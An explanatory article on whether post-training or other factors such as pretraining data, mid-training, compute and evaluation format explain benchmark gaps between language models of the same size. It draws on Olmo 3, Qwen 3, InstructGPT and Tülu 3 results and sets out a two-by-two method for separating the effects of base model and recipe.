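# Does post-training explain performance gaps between language models of the same size?

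## What can differ between two models of the same size

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers usually give its size as the number of parameters, or learned weights, it contains, so an "8B" model has eight billion. Two models of almost the same size can perform very differently, and people often attribute the difference to post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from raw text. Post-training may explain the difference in a given case, but it is only one of several things that can differ between models of the same size.

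*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how large the gaps get. It uses a single evaluation framework to compare Olmo 3 7B Think, built by a team led from the Allen Institute for AI, with six other reasoning models of 7B to 9B parameters. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Across the seven models, scores ranged from 22.4% to 91.2% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, and from 42.5% to 88.2% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple, checkable instructions.

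A handful of benchmarks recur in comparisons of this kind:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, mainly a test of knowledge.
- MMLU-Pro: a harder version of MMLU, with more answer options and more questions that need reasoning.
- GSM8K: grade-school word problems in arithmetic.
- MATH: problems from high-school mathematics competitions, marked on the final answer.
- AIME: a year's questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. There are only 30, so testers average over many attempts (32 in the Olmo comparison).
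- IFEval: requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.
- IFBench: the same idea with kinds of instruction that IFEval lacks, to see whether obedience carries over to new ones.
- AlpacaEval: open-ended requests, on which a language model used as a judge compares each answer with a reference model's. The score is the share of wins, and version 2 can adjust it for answer length.

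| Model | ZebraLogic | IFEval | IFBench | MATH | AIME 2025 | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 66.5 | 88.2 | 41.6 | 95.1 | 64.6 | 77.8 | 52.1 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 34.9 | 51.7 | 23.0 | 94.5 | 57.2 | 77.4 | 24.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 60.8 | 86.0 | 34.6 | 94.4 | 58.9 | 84.3 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.1 | 59.6 | 16.7 | 87.9 | 40.2 | 67.9 | 7.7 |
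| Qwen 3 8B | 85.2 | 87.4 | 37.1 | 95.1 | 67.8 | 85.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 3 VL 8B Think | 91.2 | 85.5 | 40.4 | 95.2 | 61.5 | 86.5 | 73.5 |
| OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B | 22.4 | 42.5 | 23.4 | 94.6 | 73.1 | 80.7 | 8.6 |

*Scores in per cent, each the mean of three runs, from Ettinger and colleagues.*

The models rank differently on different benchmarks. OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B scores lowest on ZebraLogic and IFEval but highest on AIME 2025, while on MATH six of the seven models score within one percentage point of each other. The large gaps are far too big to come from random variation between runs, which had a typical standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points on ZebraLogic and 0.9 on IFEval. Answer format might explain some of these gaps. The ZebraLogic scorer reads the solution from a structured JSON answer, so a model that solves the puzzle but formats its answer differently could be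 marked wrong.

These scores are for finished models, each trained in many stages. Olmo 3 is no longer new, but its developers released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage, so its training is convenient to follow.

### Building the base model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the whole collection of text.

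For Olmo 3 7B, that collection held 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76% of it, scientific PDFs 14% and code 7%, and the rest was mostly mathematics. The objective rewards predicting text accurately. It doesn't separately reward helpfulness, and it rewards truth only where the true answer is the most likely continuation.

Mid-training is a short last phase of pretraining that keeps this objective but switches to selected data. For Olmo 3, it covered 100 billion tokens. About 19% was synthetic mathematics, 20% code and 14% synthetic questions and answers. Another 14% was instructions with responses and worked reasoning, much of it written by other language models. Olmo 3 then trained on a further 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents, to learn to handle longer inputs. The result is the base model, where post-training starts.

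A base model may already have been trained on much of the kind of data people associate with post-training. Ettinger and colleagues took 1.1 billion of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens from the supervised fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project. Mid-training can change scores substantially. It raised Olmo 3 7B's average on a group of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8, and anyone who sees only the final model could easily credit that gain to post-training.

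Developers also differ widely in how much mid-training they do. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a second pretraining stage of about 5 trillion tokens with extra science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. This stage serves much the same purpose as Olmo's mid-training but uses about fifty times as many tokens, nearly as many as Olmo 3's entire pretraining.

### Post-training, stage by stage

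Post-training is all the training done after the base model. A recipe is one whole post-training procedure: its data, algorithms, order of stages and any other models that supply answers. Olmo 3 7B Think went through three stages, which is common but not universal.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example answers. The loss is the same −log p as before, usually counted only over the answer. Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.27 million examples, including some 670,000 on code and 360,000 on following precise instructions. They generated the answers to many of the prompts with two larger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training a model on the outputs or token probabilities of another model, the teacher, is called distillation. SFT rewards the model for matching the example answer, so it gives no credit for reaching the right result by a different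 route.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one judged better than the other. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer. If r is the score it gives an answer, its loss on a pair is

−log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the better answer's score pulls ahead. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

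Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It puts the language model's own probabilities into the same expression:

−log σ( β [ log( π(better) / π₀(better) ) − log( π(worse) / π₀(worse) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when π/π₀ rises for the better answer relative to the worse one. Training therefore reinforces whatever distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones, whether that is correctness, tone or length. For Olmo 3, the better answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the worse ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, across 200,000 prompts. No person ranked these pairs, and the developers relied on the larger model being better overall.

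In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program marks them. Ettinger and colleagues trained this way on about 105,000 prompts. For mathematics, the program compares the final result with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs test cases. For instruction following, it returns 1 only if the answer satisfies every constraint in the prompt. Open-ended chat has no such check, so a language model scores the answers between 0 and 1, which makes this reward only loosely verifiable.

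The update works by comparison within a group. The model samples several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The method can therefore only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces occasionally. This is why researchers often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, as well as ordinary accuracy (pass@1). A high pass@64 with a low pass@1 suggests that the model can reach the answer but seldom does on a given try.

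Two models can also differ in test familiarity, which is how much a model has trained on tasks of the same kind and format as the test, without having seen the test questions. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the constraints in the instruction-following prompts came from IFEval itself and from a training set made for IFBench, so the model had practised the kinds of instruction that IFEval contains. Contamination means that the training data contains the test questions themselves. Ettinger and colleagues filtered their post-training data for overlapping text to prevent contamination, but such a filter doesn't remove familiarity.

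Models can also become familiar with the kind of problems in a benchmark before post-training. For mid-training, the Olmo team generated 100 new problems similar to each of the 7,500 in MATH's training set. One way to put models on an equal footing is train-before-test, which gives them all the same task-relevant training before comparing their scores.

### The compute behind the parameter count

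Parameter count also leaves out how long a model trained. The usual estimate of pretraining compute, the arithmetic spent on pretraining, goes back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running a token through the network takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, as *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) puts it, the total in floating-point operations (FLOPs) is

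FLOPs ≈ 6ND

Olmo 3 7B trained on 6.05 trillion tokens across all its base-model stages. The Qwen report gives 36 trillion for every model in the Qwen 3 family, including the 8B.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6.05 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

The Qwen model has 14% more parameters and nearly seven times the compute. These figures are rough because "7B" and "8B" are rounded, Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embedding weights (the table that turns tokens into numbers) from N, and the formula omits some compute that grows with input length. These errors are far too small to explain a sevenfold gap. The formula also applies only to dense models, which use all their weights on every token. The largest Qwen 3 model has 235 billion parameters but activates only 22 billion per token, so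 its "size" could mean either number.

Qwen 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B already differed before post-training. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, Qwen's base model scored 67.2 on a group of mathematics benchmarks, against 54.7 for Olmo's, and 76.7 against 59.7 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Compute alone doesn't explain such gaps, because Apertus 8B scored only 29.2 on the same mathematics group despite training on 15 trillion tokens, with almost three times Olmo 3 7B's compute. The content of the training data clearly matters as well as the amount.

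### InstructGPT and the origin of the idea

The view that post-training can outweigh size owes much to OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI post-trained GPT-3 at 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, using SFT and then RLHF, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3.

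It was also cheap. Ouyang and colleagues give compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit that *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) spells out as 10¹⁵ operations a second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pretraining the 175B GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, SFT 4.9 and the reinforcement learning 60. (By the same unit Olmo 3 7B's pretraining comes to about 2,940, so a current-style 7B model can absorb four fifths of the compute of the old 175B one. Size and compute have come well apart since 2022.)

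The study measured which model's answers raters preferred. The prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. Raters still preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. But more than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. Raters were mostly judging whether a model did what the customer seemed to want. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, adds that the comparison did not establish usefulness for engineering work.

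The 1.3B InstructGPT scored well below the 175B GPT-3 on tests with fixed answers. Ouyang and colleagues report in their appendix that it scored 55.2% against 78.1% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. It scored 45.5 against 64.3 on SQuADv2, a reading test, and 14.7 against 27.5 on DROP, which needs some arithmetic over a passage. On SQuADv2 and DROP, it also scored below the 1.3B GPT-3 it started from.

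*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a starker case, in which models had to remove offensive words from a sentence using written feedback. The 1.3B InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time and the 175B GPT-3 38.5%. Following instructions in a way people like is evidently different from being able to carry them out, and the famous result that people preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's outputs to the 175B GPT-3's is about what people like.

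The best-known comparison in the InstructGPT study changed both size and post-training, so its other comparisons are more useful for models of equal size. When both models used the same 175B base, raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned that base on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached, and raters preferred InstructGPT to those versions 78% and 79% of the time. The last two comparisons test one post-training recipe against another on a single base model, and the recipe made a large difference to preference. Some of that difference probably arose because InstructGPT had trained on requests from the same source as the test prompts, while FLAN and T0 lean towards tasks that a program can score.

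## State the claim so that a comparison can test it

If two models have the same number of parameters, size can't explain why one scores higher. The "not size" part of the claim "post-training, not size, explains this gap" is therefore true by definition. The claim that post-training explains the gap still needs evidence, because the gap could also come from pretraining data and compute, mid-training, a larger teacher, or the test itself.

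Pretraining is a serious alternative explanation. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark of 38,000 questions on traditional Chinese medicine, covers 29 models from nine families. Accuracy rose with size within every family, but Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct scored 60.8% while Gemma-3-12B-It, which is eight times larger, scored 39.6%. *TCMQA* attributes the difference to training data. That is plausible because developers' text collections must differ a lot on this subject, but the families also differ in post-training, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

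The *Qwen3 Technical Report* cites its smaller models' consistent wins over open models of similar or larger size as proof that distillation worked, but some of their lead over models built on Qwen2.5, the previous generation, existed before distillation began. The Qwen3 base models had trained on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5, and in Alibaba's own tests Qwen3-8B-Base did about as well as Qwen2.5-14B-Base.

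The teachers in that case were Qwen3-32B and the 235B flagship. Distillation counts as post-training, but it also makes the teacher's size a factor. An 8B student learns from a model with four times or nearly thirty times as many parameters, and a developer without access to such a model can't use the recipe. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the result to post-training rather than size.

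Mid-training is easy to miss because it often changes along with something else. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, to see whether those trained on more tokens relied more on their written reasoning. The final release had also gone through a math-heavy mid-training stage, so the study could not attribute the jump in reliance to token count.

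### Three claims that need different evidence

People who credit post-training for a performance gap may mean any of three things. The narrowest is that post-training causes the gap between two given models. Testing this means swapping the two models' post-training recipes and seeing how the gap changes. If both models were built from the same starting model, comparing them directly already does much of this, because they differ only in what was done afterward. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark drawn from Japanese financial certification exams, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its developers made by post-training Kimi K3, scores 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3. Both have 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also outscores Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 4 with about half their parameters. That result is more striking, but it is very weak evidence about post-training because the models come from different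 developers and different base models.

A broader claim is that post-training accounts for most of the variation among models of one size. Testing it requires many models of about the same size, with enough combinations of base model and post-training recipe to separate their effects. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models on a task that requires tracking someone's false belief. A regression on parameter count, training tokens and whether the model was instruction-tuned explained 44% of the variance, and only parameter count had a significant coefficient. This result is only weak evidence against the claim, because the models varied in size and a yes-or-no variable for instruction tuning treats all recipes as equally good.

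Released models are also an awkward sample for isolating the effect of post-training. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten base models partly solved programming tasks and checked whether any of 16 attempts completed the next step. The resulting ranking agreed almost perfectly with the ranking of the models' post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults (a rank correlation of 0.988). This agreement doesn't establish that the base model decides nearly everything, because the models differ widely in size, each has its own developer's recipe, and a developer with the money to build a strong base model can probably pay for strong post-training too.

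In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about studies of public models. Their main analysis covers ten base models of roughly 7B parameters, each fine-tuned on each of ten datasets, which is the kind of grid needed to test this claim.

The remaining claim is that post-training can make up for a difference in size. One clear example is enough to show this, provided we know what training the larger model had. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models sort users' requests by purpose. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 0.632, ahead of two larger base models, Qwen2.5-7B (0.600) and Mistral-7B (0.565). Like the 1.3B InstructGPT's win over the 175B GPT-3, this result shows that post-training can improve performance more than some extra parameters do. Neither result shows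 that a good post-training recipe can overcome the same difference in size when the larger model has had ordinary post-training, because the larger models in both comparisons had none.

A claim's wording can also confuse one kind of training with another. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) compares a new multilingual model with a rival, EuroLLM, after tuning both for translation on the same dataset. The new model translated better, though the two also differ by eight billion parameters. For most language directions, it also scored closer to GPT-4.1, which the paper estimates is around 60 times its size, than to EuroLLM. The paper takes this as some evidence that training techniques mattered more than parameter count. Since both models had the same tuning data, those techniques must be mainly ones used to train the base model, so the result counts against post-training as the explanation.

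### A two-by-two swap

It helps to write a model's score as a function of three things:

score = S(base, recipe, evaluation)

The base includes the parameter count, pretraining and mid-training. The post-training recipe also has several parts. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count any output-format habits that the training introduces as part of the recipe. Swapping whole recipes shows the combined effect of these parts, so separating their effects takes further experiments.

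The evaluation covers the prompts, the settings under which the model runs and the rule for reading its answers. It can change a score more than either of the other two. Li (2026) reports in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that one 3B model scored 62.9% on GSM8K when answers in any format counted and 10.69% when only the required format did. Even an identical evaluation can favor some models over others. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave every model a pattern-completion task as raw text, without the chat format that instruction-tuned models normally receive. Instruction tuning raised the score of Llama-3.1-70B and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B.

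The invented scores below are for two base models of equal size, a and b, and two post-training recipes, r and s, all under the same evaluation.

| | Recipe r | Recipe s | Gain from using r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base a | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Base b | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Gain from using a | 10 | 8 | |

*Invented scores, in points.*

Suppose that developers have released base a with recipe r, which scores 70, and base b with recipe s, which scores 58. To get from 58 to 70, we could change the base first, for a gain of 8, and then the recipe, for a gain of 4. Or we could change the recipe first, for a gain of 2, and then the base, for a gain of 10. Both routes add up to 12 points but divide them differently, and neither order is more correct. Talkhan, Abdelbaky and Omara (2026), in *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks*, met the same problem in chemistry, where new models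 often arrive with a new way of describing molecules. Their solution, a standard one in experimental design, is to average the two routes:

recipe's average share = ½ [(70 − 66) + (60 − 58)] = 3

base's average share = ½ [(70 − 60) + (66 − 58)] = 9

interaction = (70 − 66) − (60 − 58) = 2

The two shares add up to the whole gap. The interaction means that recipe r adds two points more on base a than on base b. Talkhan and colleagues call one factor larger "in either order" only if the difference between the shares exceeds the size of the interaction. Here the difference is 6 and the interaction is 2, so the base is the larger factor in either order. Its smaller gain, 8, exceeds the recipe's larger gain, 4.

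Interactions between design changes can cancel the benefit of one of them. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five design changes in a small language model. One of them, a gate on the attention layers, reduced the loss by 0.019 when it was the only change. Across 16 combinations of the five changes, it made no clear difference on average.

The recipe accounts for a quarter of the gap between the released models but only about a tenth of the variance among the same four scores. That variance is 22.75, of which the base contributes 4.5² = 20.25, the recipe 1.5² = 2.25 and the interaction 0.5² = 0.25. (The base and recipe shares are halved before squaring because a score lies half a share above or below the mean. The interaction is divided by four for a similar reason.) Someone who reports either figure as "how much post-training explains" should say whether it refers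 to the gap or the variance.

Usually only the two released models exist. Call the missing scores x, for base a with recipe s, and y, for base b with recipe r. Then

recipe's average share = ½ (12 + y − x)

base's average share = ½ (12 + x − y)

With x = 66 and y = 60, the shares are 3 and 9, as before. With x = 60 and y = 66, they are 9 and 3. The released models score 70 and 58 in both cases, so we can't tell from their scores whether the base or the recipe matters more. The interaction, 128 − x − y, is also unknown. Testing the same two models again won't help because, as Sengupta points out about effects that a design can't distinguish, repeated runs measure variability without resolving the ambiguity.

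A third cell helps only in part. If we learn that x is 66, we know that one route gives 8 points from the base and 4 from the recipe, but we still know nothing about the other route. Li was also missing a cell when comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. At 3B, the two methods differed by at most 1.6 points. At 7B, Li's hardware could not handle full fine-tuning. Li concluded that LoRA probably did not cause the changes in algorithm ranking at 7B. That is reasonable, but it assumes that LoRA makes as little difference at 7B as at 3B, which only full fine-tuning at 7B could test.

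Even a complete table of results applies only to the four combinations of base and recipe it contains. When Talkhan and colleagues predicted how readily molecules dissolve from gas into water, their new description of the molecules mattered more than their new model when the baseline was one common description, but not clearly more when it was another. Language model comparisons also depend on the baseline, since recipe r looks important if recipe s is weak, and base a looks important if base b is weak.

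### "Good" post-training needs its own measure

The claim that a model scores higher because it had better post-training is testable only if "better" refers to something we can measure without looking at the benchmark results, preferably before running the benchmark. If the higher score is the only evidence that the post-training was better, no result could count against the claim, because whichever model scores higher will be credited with better post-training.

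Ratings of the training data are one candidate. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used a 70B language model to rate the prompts and answers in two public SFT collections, Tülu 3's and SmolTalk. From samples of about 100,000 examples each, they selected some 80,000 highly rated ones. Llama-3.1-8B generally did better when trained on this selection than on the Tülu sample, but worse overall than on the SmolTalk sample, so higher ratings did not guarantee a better model. Harada and colleagues likewise found no substantial gain from LIMA, a carefully curated dataset, over two ordinary ones when each supplied 1,000 examples.

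Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the training text is under the base model, predicted gains better in their experiments. Data with lower perplexity tended to help more. Developers can calculate perplexity before training, but it depends on the base model, so a dataset may be good for one model and poor for another of the same size.

The number of examples is easier to specify. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 base models, varying the order and mixture of mathematical skills. Only adding data reliably improved the score, by about 0.046 per doubling. The smallest difference they could detect was 0.031 for a comparison fixed in advance, but 0.144 for one chosen by searching through the scores afterward.

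Post-training compute can also be estimated. For SFT, the 6ND formula applies with D as the number of post-training tokens, while reinforcement learning also requires compute to generate the answers. Comparing the totals can at least show whether the better-performing model had more post-training.

The choice of teacher is also known beforehand, but a larger teacher isn't necessarily better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "learnability gap", in which small models learn more from the short reasoning of smaller teachers than from long reasoning they can't absorb.

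A benchmark score from partway through post-training is a poor substitute for any of these. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), training Qwen3 on more SFT examples substantially raised its score after SFT but did not change its score after reinforcement learning.

### The order of checks

The cheap checks come first, since any of them may make the expensive ones unnecessary.

1. Write down the claim, the models and the benchmark, and say what would count as better post-training.
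2. Score the models with suitable prompts and one rule for reading answers, over several runs. If the gap disappears, stop.
3. Find out whether the models share a base. If they do, the gap comes from the recipe, including any teacher.
4. If they don't, score the base models on the same test and compare their pretraining tokens and mid-training data.
5. Look for the missing cells, or train them: each recipe on each base.
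6. Give every version the same practice on the task, in case one was more familiar with it, and measure the gap again.

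## Compare recipes on one base model

Comparing two recipes on one base model is the cleanest test of a post-training effect, because the models share their parameter count, pretraining and mid-training. The comparison fills one row of the two-by-two table, so it doesn't show what either recipe would do on another base. The test takes fairly little compute, because nobody has to repeat the pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of Tülu 3 8B, for example, took six hours on 32 GPUs.

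Each model's starting point is worth checking because developers often build on someone else's finished model instead of the base, and the new model has then had post-training from both developers.

### Tülu 3 and its rivals on Llama 3.1

Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) is old but unusually well suited to this test because Meta released both the base models and its own post-trained versions, called Instruct, and several other teams post-trained the same bases. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did so at 8B, 70B and 405B in *Tülu 3*. Their recipe is SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then DPO, then RLVR. GPT-4o wrote many of the example answers, so the recipe also includes a strong teacher. They scored their models alongside Meta's Instruct models and Nous Research's Hermes 3 in one evaluation framework.

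| Recipe on Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety | Average of all 12 tests | Average without AlpacaEval and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 | 41.9 | 76.0 | 28.4 | 57.9 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| Meta's Instruct | 56.4 | 88.0 | 33.4 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 78.0 |
| Tülu 3 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 49.8 | 88.3 | 76.2 | 77.7 |

*Scores from Lambert and colleagues; the last column is calculated from them. "Safety" averages six tests, mostly of whether a model refuses harmful requests.*

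The order was the same at the other sizes. At 8B, Meta's Instruct averaged 62.9 and Tülu 3 averaged 65.1. At 405B, on a slightly different set of ten tests, Hermes 3 averaged 73.5, Meta's Instruct averaged 79.0, and Tülu 3 averaged 80.7.

The post-training recipe clearly matters. On the same 70B base, the average scores of Hermes 3 and Tülu 3 differ by 7.7 points. Moving the Tülu recipe from the 8B base to the 70B one adds 11.1 points, so switching between these two recipes changes the average about two thirds as much as a ninefold difference in size. Some of the 7.7 points may not reflect skill, since Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores came from format failures or repetitive output.

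Tülu 3's lead over Meta's own recipe is much less solid. At 70B, all of it comes from AlpacaEval and the safety tests, and Meta's model is very slightly ahead on the other ten tests. At 8B, leaving out the same two scores cuts the lead from about two points to half a point. Someone who cares mainly about reasoning, knowledge and code would have little reason to prefer either model.

The finished 70B model's 2.1-point lead is also smaller than the variation between SFT runs. Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT stage with different random seeds and otherwise identical settings. The three 70B runs had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, a range of 2.6 points, and the team kept the best one. The later stages could widen or narrow that range. Five runs at 8B stayed within 0.3 points of each other, so the lead there is more likely to be real.

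The team had also set aside seven benchmarks and didn't look at their scores while developing the recipe. On these, the order of the top two reverses:

| Average on the seven unseen tests | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 | 30.7 | 43.1 |
| Meta's Instruct | 36.4 | 51.3 |
| Tülu 3 | 34.2 | 47.2 |

*From Lambert and colleagues.*

The Tülu team chose its data and settings using the first 12 tests, which probably favored Tülu 3 on them. The other seven may favor Meta, since Lambert and colleagues don't know whether Meta used some of them for the same purpose. The reversal also doesn't hold on every test. At 70B, Tülu 3 scored 48.0 against 43.8 for Meta's model on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but 49.8 against 62.4 on DeepMind Mathematics, where the scorer sometimes mishandled Tülu 3's LaTeX answers. Holding the base fixed removes one explanation for a gap, but which of two good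 recipes looks better still depends on the tests. Hermes 3's last place is more certain because it holds on both sets of tests.

Changing only the recipe can move individual scores in surprising ways. PopQA tests recall of facts about obscure people and things, which a model should mostly learn in pretraining. Yet at 8B, Meta's Instruct scored 20.2 and Tülu 3 scored 29.1, while at 70B they scored 46.4 and 46.5. Both 8B models were trained on the same pretraining text, so I would guess the gap has more to do with how they answer than with what they learned, but the scores alone can't show this.

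NVIDIA's Nemotron Llama 3.1 70B doesn't belong in the first table because it starts from Meta's Instruct model, but comparing the two shows the effect of another round of post-training. The AlpacaEval score nearly doubled, from 33.4 to 66.1, while IFEval fell from 88.0 to 79.9 and DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, fell from 77.0 to 68.8. The overall average dropped from 74.1 to 72.0. The extra post-training evidently improved the model only if the sole aim is to produce answers that a judge prefers.

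The Tülu 3 data made a much larger difference against a weaker baseline. Lambert and colleagues compared SFT on their new data with SFT on the data from Tülu 2, the project's previous version. The 8B models averaged 60.1 with the new data and 48.3 with the old, a gap of almost 12 points and several times the one between Tülu 3 and Meta's Instruct. This comparison is slightly less controlled, because some models in that table started from Llama 3.0 and others from 3.1. Post-training could therefore easily explain a large gap between two same-sized models if one has an outdated recipe, but a large gap in the average needs more explanation when both recipes are strong and recent.

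### The mathematics gap with Qwen

One of the largest gaps in these results is between models with different bases. On MATH, the two recipes on Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same, with 42.5 for Meta's Instruct and 43.7 for Tülu 3. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is slightly smaller, scored 69.9. But its average over all 12 tests was only 1.4 points above Tülu 3's.

Two teams separately post-trained the same Llama base model and ended up within 1.2 points of each other. The Tülu 3 team, at least, does not seem to have neglected mathematics, which made up more than a third of its SFT prompts. Qwen's lead of a further 26 points is a lot to attribute to Alibaba being better at post-training in general. The gap suggests a cause specific to Qwen, either its base model or the mathematics data Alibaba used.

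The gap also appears outside MATH. In a trial of prompts for DeepMind Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 54.7 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 39.4, so leaked MATH questions cannot fully explain the gap. With a prompt adapted from base-model testing, both models did badly and the gap nearly vanished (21.2 and 20.0). On the easier GSM8K, the two models scored about the same, 83.8 and 83.4.

We can't tell from these results whether the base or the recipe is responsible, because the finished Qwen model differs from the finished Llama models in both. Mathematics data, for example, can enter at any stage. It belongs to the base if Alibaba added it during pretraining or mid-training, and to the recipe if it was added later.

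The similar scores on Llama suggest that these two recipes are about equally good at this test, but another recipe might do better. At 70B, three recipes on one Llama base ranged from 41.9 to 63.0 on MATH. The training data also matters. When Lambert and colleagues left the mathematics data out of their 8B SFT run, the MATH score fell from 31.5 to 23.5 and the GSM8K score from 76.2 to 64.1. A recipe with far more mathematics data, or better data, might lift Llama 3.1 8B well above 43.7.

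Results are missing for Llama post-trained with Alibaba's recipe and for Qwen's base model post-trained with Tülu's. Either would help to settle whether post-training explains the performance gap. Outsiders can only run the second experiment, because Alibaba hasn't released its post-training data.

### Changing only the fine-tuning data

Djuhera and colleagues changed only the SFT data to see what that part of a recipe contributes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each of several datasets with the same settings, then repeated this with SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face. They scored every fine-tuned model on 14 benchmarks.

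The two main collections, Tülu 3 and SmolTalk, are quite different. About 95% of Tülu 3's examples are a single question and answer, and over a third are mathematics. About 70% of SmolTalk's examples are longer conversations, and SmolTalk has much more editing, creative writing and advice.

To rate the examples, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct sort each one into one of 12 kinds of task and grade its prompt on a five-step scale from "very poor" to "excellent". They rated answers in two ways. For single exchanges, a separate reward model scored the collection's answer and a reference model's answer to the same prompt, and the rating was the difference:

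Δr = r(collection's answer) − r(reference answer)

A positive rating means the collection's answer scored higher. For longer conversations, the 70B model instead gave a score from 0 to 5, because generating a whole reference conversation was impractical.

Nearly 90% of the longer conversations received a 5, often even when the opening prompt was poor, so these ratings do little to distinguish between examples in a collection like SmolTalk. The ratings also depend on the judge. When the researchers used Qwen2-72B-Instruct instead, it rated far more of the prompts as excellent.

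They built their own collection, TuluTalk, from the two sources in three steps:

1. Keep every example with an excellent prompt and a top answer, meaning a 5 for a conversation or a rating above the median for a single exchange.
2. Find the kinds of task whose share of the data has now fallen by more than a set amount.
3. For those tasks, add back excellent prompts with slightly weaker answers, and good prompts with the best answers.

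The last two steps came from the trial on smaller samples. Selecting on quality alone had cut information-seeking requests to 12% of the data, compared with 25% in Tülu and 20% in SmolTalk. Adding back about 3,000 examples raised Llama's score from 66.6 to 69.5 on GSM8K and from 48.8 to 51.2 on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions.

Applied to the full collections, the procedure kept 808,000 examples. That is 14% fewer than Tülu has and roughly a quarter fewer than SmolTalk.

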